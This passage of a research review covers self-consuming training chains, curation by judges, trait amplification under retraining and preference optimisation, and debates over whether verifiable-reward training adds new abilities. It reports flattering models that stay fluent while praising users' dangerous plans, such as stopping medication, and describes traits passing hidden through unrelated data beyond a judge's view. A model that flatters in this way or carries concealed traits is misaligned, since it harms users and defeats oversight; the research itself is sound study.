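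They tested this with a generator of small photographs in ten categories. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and a simulated user selected 2,500 according to how confidently an image classifier labelled them as aeroplanes. Over ten rounds, the generator's output collapsed to aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it thought most likely. This reward wasn't tied to any one category, but the classifier was more confident about some than others. The categories became increasingly unequal, which shows that a judge can change a chain's output in a way that nobody intended.

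### Adding original data in every round

When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the second experiment with real images making up two thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The fixed data limited how far the model moved, much as a fixed anchor does.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) derives the end point for very many candidates. In the two-answer example, if the starting model supplies 10% of each round's data and the users' choices supply the rest, the better answer settles at 84%. It settles at 23% if the starting model supplies 50%, and at 1.2% if it supplies 90%. With this mix, the long-run outcome depends on both the prior and the signal, and the share of data from the starting model determines how much each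 one matters.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of candidates *K*, the chain converges to a single end point from any start if the share of fixed reference data exceeds (*K* − 1)/*K*. For a choice among four pictures, this means more than 75%. They leave open whether the chain also converges with a smaller share.

### Judges who disagree

People who choose training data have different tastes. Zhao and colleagues model this by adding a separate random amount to each candidate's reward. With no reference data, the chain still collapses to the outputs with the highest average exp(reward), so strong enthusiasm counts heavily. With very many candidates, an answer that a fifth of people rate 3 and everyone else rates 0 will beat an answer that everyone rates 1, although the first answer's average rating is only 0.6.

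Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, changed the setup slightly and reached a different conclusion. For each selection in their model, one of two judges scores all the candidates and must pick one. A judge that prefers a rare kind of output will therefore select it whenever it appears among the candidates. The rarer that kind of output becomes, the more this preference affects its relative share.

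Suppose 70% of selections come from judges who prefer formal answers and 30% from judges who prefer casual ones. The two groups have equally strong preferences, and each judge sees a very large number of candidates. The table shows the long-run share of formal answers, calculated from Falahati and colleagues' update rule.

| Reward difference between the two styles | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
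| Long-run share of formal answers | 100% | 93% | 76% | 70% |

When preferences are strong, the split matches each group's share of the selections, but when the reward difference falls below about 0.85, the majority's style takes over completely. Under Zhao and colleagues' assumptions, formal answers would take over in all four columns, because each candidate's score would come from a separate random draw of taste. A developer who wants to preserve minority preferences therefore needs to know how many people hold each view and whether one person compares all the candidates or different people score them separately.

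Falahati and colleagues prove that neither judge's favorite group of outputs disappears if the two judges' preferences differ enough and both groups have some probability at the start. Their result does not guarantee that all the variety within each group survives, or that any output neither judge likes survives.

### Judges influenced by the model

So far the judge's standards have stayed the same, but people who read a model's output may come to like its style. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) modelled users whose tastes move a little towards the model's average output after each round. They cite earlier experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about.

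If the model trains only on these users' choices, any single output can become a stable end point. If the model already strongly favours one output and the users' tastes lean the same way, their choices reinforce that preference and the model converges to that output alone. The starting point then determines the outcome. Wei and colleagues prove that if each round also includes enough fixed reference data, the model reaches the same end point from every start.

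A judge can therefore override the model's starting point only if its standards don't change with the model. This dependence is more direct when a model judges its own output. The results above concern one model in isolation, but *When and How Human Curation Backfires* extends the analysis to several models that train on one another's output, where human curation can have the opposite of its intended effect.

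### What a judge leaves to the prior

A judge can choose only among outputs that the model produces. In the reward formula, an output outside the model's support has probability zero, and multiplying zero by any reward gives zero.

Very rare outputs are nearly as hard to reach. If the best answer starts with a probability of one in a million and each round multiplies its odds by *e*, it becomes the most likely answer after 14 rounds. But this calculation assumes unlimited samples. A batch of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing the answer, and the judge cannot select an answer that isn't there. Real networks can assign some probability to answers missing from their training data, so a rare answer might appear later. Whether it does depends on how the network generalises, which is part of its prior.

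The prior also determines the final probabilities of outputs that tie for the highest reward. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 3% and 1%, and wrong answers make up the other 96%. Rewarding correctness eliminates the wrong answers but keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between the correct ones, so they end at 75% and 25%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in general, the limit is the first model's distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that when judges disagree, the limit is the same distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest average score.

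With finite batches, one of the two correct answers eventually disappears by chance, as the surnames did under unfiltered retraining. The more common answer has about a 75% chance of surviving, so the prior still determines how likely each answer is to survive.

Zhao and colleagues show that without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can move the limit to entirely different outputs, provided some outputs were already almost as good as the best. But convergence to the new limit can take a very long time. If the better of two answers has a reward only 0.01 higher, with β = 1 and starting odds of 99 to 1 against it, it needs about 460 rounds to become as likely as the other. After ten rounds its probability has risen only from 1% to 1.1%. Over the number of rounds developers are likely to run, the prior therefore determines which outputs are favored when rewards are nearly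 equal, as well as when they are exactly equal.

For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same reward to short and long solutions, or polite and blunt ones, if their answers are the same. If both styles lead to correct answers equally often, later models keep the starting model's preference between them. If longer solutions are correct slightly more often, they earn more reward on average, even though the program doesn't measure length, and enough rounds of training will make the model's solutions longer.

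## Experiments with chains of language models

The theorems about priors and judges describe idealised learners, and only experiments can show whether language models behave like them. Some experiments update a network's weights at every generation. Others use *prompted chains*, in which the weights never change and each new prompt contains data based on the previous answer. Prompted chains need much less compute, but they leave out the weight updates that cause most of the problems in real training loops.

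### Chains made from prompts

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used prompted chains to measure GPT-4's priors. In one task, they gave the model the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked it to predict his age at death. If GPT-4 answered 80, a program picked a new age at random between 1 and 80 and put it in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains for 12 generations each, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers would vary. If GPT-4 samples from a posterior, the theorem of Griffiths and Kalish implies that the final answers will follow its prior over lifespans.

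The researchers estimated that the answers settled after 2 generations for lifespans, 3 for cake baking times and 11 for films' box-office takings. The most common answers matched those that earlier researchers had obtained from people with the same method. The distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate these reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

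A recovered prior should also predict the model's answers to new questions. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on. Predictions based on the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's new answers, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 with the flat prior, although the flat prior's typical error was slightly smaller. The chains probably did recover some real information about GPT-4, but it did little to improve the predictions in this test.

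Another task shows that it can be hard to tell when a chain has converged. Each prompt gave the results of ten coin flips, and GPT-4 estimated how often the coin would land heads. The chains started from coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and gradually moved towards coins that almost always landed heads or almost always landed tails. Yet the paper lists these chains as having converged after one generation. For the protein task, the researchers tested for convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. If they used it here too, it could easily have missed the change, because the estimates spread out from the middle in both directions.

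Ren and colleagues used chains of prompted language models to test whether a bias grows over generations, as their theory of best-guess learners predicts. In each generation, a model received examples showing which objects were present when a light was on or off. It then wrote a rule stating, for each of five objects, whether the object turned the light on, did not, or had an unknown effect. It used this rule to write new examples for the next generation.

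To create a bias they could control, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made a rule containing "screen: off" more likely. When the examples offered little evidence against the biased rule, "screen: off" became almost certain at five of the six bias strengths tested. It became dominant less often when the examples offered more such evidence.

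This result fits the theory, but the researchers could not measure the model's prior directly, because the task requires at least one example. If the instruction alone already made "screen: off" very probable, a chain of sampling learners would also have ended there. The experiment therefore can't show whether the chain magnified a weak bias or converged to a strong one.

Ren and colleagues also added a check to each generation. Either the model itself or an external program tested whether the new rule explained the original eight examples, and the model then revised the rule. The table shows how many chains ended with a rule that explained all eight examples and had the screen off, which was the intended answer.

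| Model | No check | Model checks its own rule | Program checks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 10% | not tested | 30% |

The program's check helped every model, while the model's own check made Claude's results worse. This supports the idea that a judge is most useful when it adds reliable outside information. However, both checks used the original examples in every generation, so part of the benefit may come from this reuse.

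In a second task, models invented acronyms. Of the 20 acronyms in the starting set, between 2 and 10 (10% to 50%) were common English words. Without a filter, common words made up between 44% and 98% of the final acronyms. The researchers then let only uncommon acronyms pass to the next generation. They report that this pushed the share of common words below its starting level, but their table shows such a drop for only one of the five starting mixtures. On average, the share rose slightly, from 30% to 35%. So even when every example in the prompt was an uncommon acronym, about a third of the model's new ones were common words, which the filter had to remove in every generation.

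### Ten generations of retraining

Prompted chains can't show what repeated training does to a network. Guo and colleagues studied this with restarted chains of LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. Their main measure was *compositionality*, here meaning how closely the structure of sentences follows their meaning. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event with the same structure. A model whose text contains many such pairs gets a high score.

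The researchers predicted that this score would rise and then fall, based on experiments in which people learned artificial languages and passed them on. Such languages become easier to learn at each step, which at first makes them more systematic. But if nobody has to use them to communicate, they eventually become too simple to express much. The table shows the scores for LLaMA-2.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
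|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Best 70% of passages | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

In the filtered chains, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, acted as the judge. It rated every passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Only the best 70% went into training. When the researchers kept a random 70% instead, the chain's score ended at 0.33, almost the same as without a filter. Both filters removed the same amount of text, so the benefit came from which passages the judge chose. With a judge from a different model family, the score was 0.47, nearly the same as with LLaMA-2-13B, which makes it less likely that the chain was just copying LLaMA-2-13B's style.

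Filtering kept the score above its starting value for all ten generations, but the score fell from 0.51 to 0.48 over the last five. The judge may have delayed the decline instead of preventing it.

The initial rise may only mean that a first round of retraining cleans up the errors and oddities in ordinary web text. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues also started chains from 50,000 artificial passages with completely regular grammar. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 by the third generation and then fell to 0.33. They take the small rise as proof that more than cleaning was involved, but the evidence for the rise is much weaker than the evidence for the fall. The rise was only 0.02, while the final scores of five identical runs without a filter ranged from 0.29 to 0.33, and Mistral's score peaked at only 0.53 from the same kind of data.

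The regular passages are more informative about whether a chain forgets its starting point. The two kinds of seed data initially differed by 0.11 in compositionality. The gap fell to 0.07 after three generations and 0.02 after ten, shrinking by roughly 16% per generation, as we would expect if the chains were converging to their prior.

Neither chain had reached its limit by generation 10. The unfiltered chain's score was still falling by about 0.023 per generation between generations 7 and 10, compared with 0.030 between generations 5 and 7. If these changes kept shrinking at the rate given by the paper's exponential fit, the score would fall by about another 0.1, to roughly 0.21. The text at generation 10 is therefore only a rough guide to the model's prior.

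Other changes show the prior's contribution more clearly. Without a filter, the number of different words fell by half, from 28,412 to 14,209, and irregular verb forms declined by 43%. By the third generation, the models were writing "wringed" instead of "wrung", while common forms such as "went" lasted much longer. Sampling error alone can explain why a rare form disappears, but not why "wringed" replaced it. The models used the regular pattern they already favoured, as best-guess learners did in the simulations of Dowman and colleagues.

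As expected, compositionality also peaked sooner with less data, after one or two generations with 5,000 passages per generation compared with three generations with 50,000. Lowering the temperature moved the peak earlier too, but this is a less clean test because a low temperature favours common outputs even when the amount of data stays the same.

Guo and colleagues made five predictions, including that rare constructions would be lost before common ones, and report that the data confirmed all five. Their paper is a preprint. They did five runs per condition and measured compositionality only in English. Results that match the predictions this closely need independent replication. If they are replicated, they support the view that unfiltered retraining draws the text towards patterns the model already favours, and that a judge checking whether the text is useful can counteract this.

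### A matching chain trained on real text

Any further training changes a model, even on human-written text. When each model in a chain starts from its predecessor's weights, it is therefore hard to know how much of the change comes from training on model output. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing two such chains over five generations. Each model trained only on its predecessor's text in one chain, and on the same amount of fresh real text in the other.

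The researchers measured each model's *perplexity* on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. After five generations, the perplexity of Pythia-160M, a small model, was 2.13 times as high in the chain trained on model output as in the matching chain. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, it was 1.46 times as high.

The matching chain changed the first estimate considerably, because Pythia's perplexity also rose when it trained on real text, from 23.2 to about 30. Comparing the last model with the original would have suggested that model output had made perplexity about 2.75 times as high, but part of that increase came from the additional training.

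Gupte and colleagues also used *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. An autoencoder built for the original model described later models less and less accurately, and in Gemma accuracy fell much more in a late layer than in an early one. Adjusting the autoencoder to each new model largely restored its accuracy, but in Pythia, information that a few features had captured was then spread over more of them. Anyone who monitors a chain with tools built for the first model would have to update the tools and then check that individual features still mean the same thing.

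This is good evidence that unfiltered model output causes cumulative damage, but the experiment ran each chain only once. The two chains also can't show where the process ends, because five generations are too few and nothing suggests the gap had stopped growing.

### Seeded traits usually fade

Roe and colleagues tested whether a particular bad trait grows stronger over successive generations of models. They seeded models with one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, flattery, hopelessness and contempt for humanity. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100, based on answers to 12 everyday questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above that of the first seeded model.

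In restarted chains trained on documents, this happened in 12 of 270 runs. The count may be too high, because the rule uses the highest score from several generations and so picks up some chance fluctuations. In most runs the trait stayed about the same or faded.

The amount of text passed on made a large difference. In several of the amplified cases, each model trained on 30 documents, and the amplification disappeared with 50. With 250 or 1,000 chat answers per generation, one trait, a mystical and emotional way of talking, stayed roughly constant. In another set of runs with moderately large samples, it lasted for at least 20 generations. The Bayesian theory predicts this for a restarted chain. The starting model rarely shows the trait, so its prior pulls the chain back towards ordinary answers, and the pull is weaker when each generation sees more data. But a trait that lasts 20 generations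 could still be fading too slowly to notice.

Roe and colleagues then tried to repeat the cases in which chains trained on chat answers had amplified a trait. When they reused the original seeded model and changed only the random choices in later generations, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 runs.

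The second figure is only limited reassurance. Small changes in the number of examples strongly affected whether a model picked up a trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 raised the score from just over 5% to over 40%. A retrained model often failed to pick up the trait in the first place, so later generations had nothing to amplify. The result shows that such accidents are hard to reproduce from a tiny dataset, but it is weaker evidence about a trait that is already well established.

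When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent. Models seeded with superstitious optimism ended up writing rows of lucky emoji, and those seeded with hopelessness repeated apologies. The researchers describe this as a natural protection, because people would notice that something was wrong. The protection failed for flattery, since some of those models remained fluent while praising users for dangerous plans such as stopping their medication.

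The experiments used small datasets and single questions, so they can't rule out stronger effects in large-scale training. Roe and colleagues also cite a contrary result from 2025. Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2, an older model, on political articles it had generated, and its political bias increased.

### Why preference training amplified traits

Traits grew much more reliably under *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues always took the chosen answer from the latest model and the rejected answer from the starting model. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version.

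A small calculation shows why this design keeps making a trait more common. Suppose the starting model gives superstitious answers 10% of the time. Pairs with two superstitious answers or two plain ones don't favour either style, so the table counts only the mixed pairs out of every 100.

| Superstitious answers from the latest model | Pairs that favour superstition | Pairs that favour plain answers |
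|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 20% | 18 | 8 |
| 40% | 36 | 6 |
| 80% | 72 | 2 |

If the latest model is no more superstitious than the starting model, the two kinds of pair cancel out. Once it is slightly more superstitious, training pushes it further in the same direction, and the next set of pairs is even more one-sided. The training signal rewards distance from the starting model, however superstitious the latest model has already become. Similarly, a model trained with a judge that rejects only long summaries keeps writing shorter ones.

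In continued chains, superstitious optimism grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. The mystical style also grew strongly. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. Superstition grew similarly when the researchers took the rejected answers from the model two generations back instead of from the starting model.

Restarting each generation from the original model mostly removed the amplification. A restarted model gets only one round of training, however one-sided the pairs are, whereas a continued model accumulates the effects of every round. Continuing from the previous weights was not enough on its own to cause amplification, since a continued chain of the same model trained on documents showed none.

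The protection from restarting probably depends on keeping each round short. Let *D* be the logarithm of the trait's odds in the latest model divided by its odds in the starting model. If training continued until the model matched the preferences exactly, each generation would change *D* as follows:

- in a continued chain, *D* is multiplied by 1 + 1/β;
- in a restarted chain, *D* is multiplied by 1/β.

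The setting β controls how strongly training resists change, and the researchers used values from 0.025 to 0.4. With β = 0.1, the two factors are 11 and 10, so both chains would reach an extreme almost equally fast. In the main experiments, however, each model made only one pass through 40 to 160 pairs, which stops far short of an exact match. In restarted chains, a trait grew only with a constant learning rate and larger datasets, and the growth stopped after the second generation. Developers who rely on restarting would need to test it with the amount of training they use.

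The models also lost less coherence here. GPT-4o-mini still rated most answers as coherent, although in one example the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth generation. In runs where superstition grew, the range of plausible next words widened at first, so the models were not just repeating one answer. Roe and colleagues consider this setting the most worrying because a model can become more biased while still appearing to work.

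Ren and colleagues found a related effect in a continued chain with a more realistic judge. They trained Llama-2-7B on its own answers after another language model had picked the most and least helpful ones. The answers became more helpful according to GPT-4, but also much longer. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the answers remained helpful, but a stronger demand for brevity made them less helpful.

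They interpret the growing length as a bias in the model's prior that the chain magnified. But the judge may also have favored long answers, and changing only the judge's instructions changed the outcome. The experiment is therefore at least as good evidence for the influence of the training signal as for that of the prior. Separating the two would require a judge whose ratings are known not to depend on length.

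### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In all these experiments with traits, someone reading the training data could have spotted the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mention it. For example, Tang, Anand and Paulo passed on animal preferences through number sequences, and the preferences transferred far more strongly when teacher and student had started as the same model.

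A restarted chain meets this condition in every generation, because all its models have the same starting weights. Restarting may therefore prevent preference training from building up a trait while still allowing this hidden transfer. A judge who reads the text for signs of the trait would find nothing to remove. Switching to a different starting model partway through the chain should weaken the transfer.

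These experiments used one teacher and one student, so they don't show that a hidden trait would last. Even the openly expressed traits that Roe and colleagues seeded usually faded or stayed the same when each model simply imitated the one before it. A hidden trait may fade faster, since each student has less evidence to learn it from.

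## Whether reward training takes a model beyond its starting abilities

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reward training can produce abilities that the starting model lacked. Reward training can't raise a probability of exactly zero, but language models give nearly every possible text at least a tiny probability. Training on one problem can also change how a network handles another.

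The argument is about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. If RLVR only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, the prior limits how much many rounds of it can improve the model, but if RLVR adds new abilities, the training signal can take the model past that limit.

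### Counting success over many attempts

Most of the evidence uses a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a test has 100 problems. On 60 of them, training raises the success rate per attempt from 20% to 70%. On the other 40, it lowers the rate from 0.5% to 0.01%. The table shows the average pass@k over all 100 problems.

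| Attempts per problem (*k*) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 56% | 76% | 99.7% |
| After training | 42% | 60% | 60% | 64% |

A user who asks once is much better off with the trained model. But with 1,000 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model solves almost none of the 40 hard ones.

Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing *n* answers, counting the correct ones, and calculating the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* include at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 1,000, for example, pass@500 is about 75%.

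### The starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Reward-trained models scored higher at small *k*, but their starting models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. The next table shows results from one run, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition mathematics and tested on new problems of the same kind.

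| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

Of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 at least once. A reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The starting model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training had selected them from solutions the starting model could already write.

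Lucky guesses could explain some of the starting model's success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the correct answer 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easiest to guess and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. In five of the six clear cases, the starting model had written at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

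Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every *k* measured. A worked solution gives the model far more outside information than a verdict of right or wrong.

The main reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. The project periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can go, so the reference moves in steps and the total change can be larger. ProRL argued that such training can extend a model's abilities, especially on tasks where the starting model does poorly.

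In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues, including some of ProRL's developers, tested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Results varied widely between tasks, as three sets of puzzles show.

| Task | Model | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Starting model | 0% | 10% | 48% |
| Dice | ProRL | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving boxes | Starting model | 2% | 13% | 25% |
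| Moving boxes | ProRL | 10% | 26% | 37% |
| Counting legs | Starting model | 4% | 24% | 40% |
| Counting legs | ProRL | 28% | 30% | 30% |

With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved every dice problem too. On the box puzzles, ProRL still scored 49% to the starting model's 35% at 16,384 attempts. Across all the tests, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

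Chance affects which questions appear in these counts, because a model that rarely solves a question may fail on it in one test and succeed in the next. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses should be about equal. A ratio of nearly 4 to 1 is strong evidence that training made some correct solutions harder to reach, even though it made many others much easier.

### What repeated failure can show

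A model that fails *n* times in a row may still have some chance of success, however large *n* is. Wu and colleagues give the standard upper limit on the success rate per attempt, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. The limit is about 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.037% after 8,192.

Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Calling a solution "absent" from a model is therefore useful only relative to a given number of attempts. If a training run is unlikely to produce a single success, a judge that only accepts or rejects answers will probably give it nothing to reinforce.

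That budget covers the whole run. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt of solving each of 1,000 similar problems, and training makes 160 attempts at each. The model has only a 1.6% chance of solving any given problem, but it should succeed about 16 times across the run. If the problems share a method, rewarding those successes can improve its performance on all 1,000. A test with 256 attempts per problem would have classed nearly all of them as beyond the starting model's abilities.

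Long problems can similarly hide an ability. If a model gets each step right 40% of the time, it completes all ten steps of a problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on short problems raised the per-step rate to 90%, the model would solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes this explanation for how RLVR produces new capabilities. Whether the result counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, because every step was already in the prior but the model almost never produced the complete solution.

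### Evidence that training adds abilities

The clearest case comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The puzzles use a newly invented programming syntax so that no model could have seen solutions in that form. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at every problem. With 100 test problems, that puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300.

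Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. Fewer than 1% of programs succeeded for about another 450 steps, after which the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

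Both runs used the same pass-or-fail reward, but in one of them, earlier training with partial credit had made complete solutions common enough to reinforce. This is good evidence that a richer signal can take a model well beyond what it could do in practice before. In tests on other tasks, the trained models also handled harder problems and new combinations of skills, but they usually failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

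Easier problems can have a similar effect to partial credit. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that had earned no reward on a search task began to solve it once the training set included simpler versions.

The gains from reward training still depend on what the prior contains. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares two starting models on questions that require combining remembered facts with facts in the prompt. When the starting model had already learned the two skills separately, the reward-trained version stayed clearly ahead of it even with 512 attempts. A starting model that lacked the separate skills caught up with its trained version after only 32 attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reward training carried over to unfamiliar contexts only if pretraining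 had included at least a few examples of them.

### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model learned nothing new. In the paper's setup, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours.

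In their run, most of the useful learning happened early. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping earlier would have avoided most of that loss.

They also trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on difficult tests. With no correct attempts to reinforce, the improvement presumably came from making the observed wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers. More varied answers could raise pass@256 without any new ability, so this result is weaker evidence than the factory puzzles.

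Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems stopped being solvable. A few of these gains are probably luck, since a model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the starting model rarely solves. With only a few attempts, training may settle on a common wrong answer before the rare correct one appears. The paper's remedy protects rare correct solutions but doesn't find ones the starting model lacks. A narrower study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), concludes that in arithmetic, RLVR changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents errors internally.

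These results conflict less than the papers' wording implies. Training with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, and it loses some rare ones. Training that gives partial credit or gradually increases the difficulty can teach a model solutions it had almost no chance of finding before. Most of the experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the much larger training runs of leading developers.

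### Random and wrong rewards

If most of the improvement comes from the prior, even a useless reward might produce some of it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
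| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed the same or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong.

The researchers traced much of the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, which it did in 65% of its answers although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% or less for the others. Random and wrong rewards both raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the Qwen model's score by 15 points without training, but lowered a Llama model's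 score by almost 22.

It is still puzzling that a random reward favours any habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so random rewards push a word's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one update can change a probability. With a limit of 20%, the allowed range for a word with a probability of 1% is 0.8% to 1.2%. Once the probability is outside that range, the algorithm ignores pushes that would move it further away but keeps those that bring it back.

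For a word with a probability of 90%, the range would be 72% to 108%. The probability can't exceed 100%, so it can leave the range only at the bottom, where the remaining updates all raise it. On average, clipping therefore makes likely words more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the consistent gains disappeared, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two alternatives and calls the question open. One is that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test that Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that meaningless rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised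 answers.

The other explanation is that strong models in general benefit from random rewards. It rests on the claims that clipping is too weak to provide a training signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. It also points out that Qwen's score depends heavily on how the prompt asks for the answer, which makes the starting score of 49.4% an unreliable baseline.

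Contamination probably explains part of the effect. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewards based on something other than the correct answer changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But all three explanations attribute the gain to something the model already had before reward training, whether a habit, memorised answers or general skill.

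This makes random rewards useful for measuring a prior. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies them to versions of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. Early versions barely improved under random or correct rewards. Later ones improved only under correct rewards, though in the middle of further training some also reached high accuracy with random ones. A study that reports gains from a new reward should therefore compare it with a random reward and test more than one model family.

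### When the model is its own judge

Developers often lack correct answers, so they let the model rate its own output. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives the name *sharpening* to any process that moves a model towards the responses it rates most highly. The simplest such rating is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a response. In the reward formula with β = 1 and the previous model as the anchor, this gives

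new probability ∝ old probability × exp(ln(old probability)) = (old probability)²

Each round therefore squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose every question has three possible answers, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The most common answer is correct on 30 of 100 questions, and the second most common is correct on the other 70. The table shows how often the model answers correctly.

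| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
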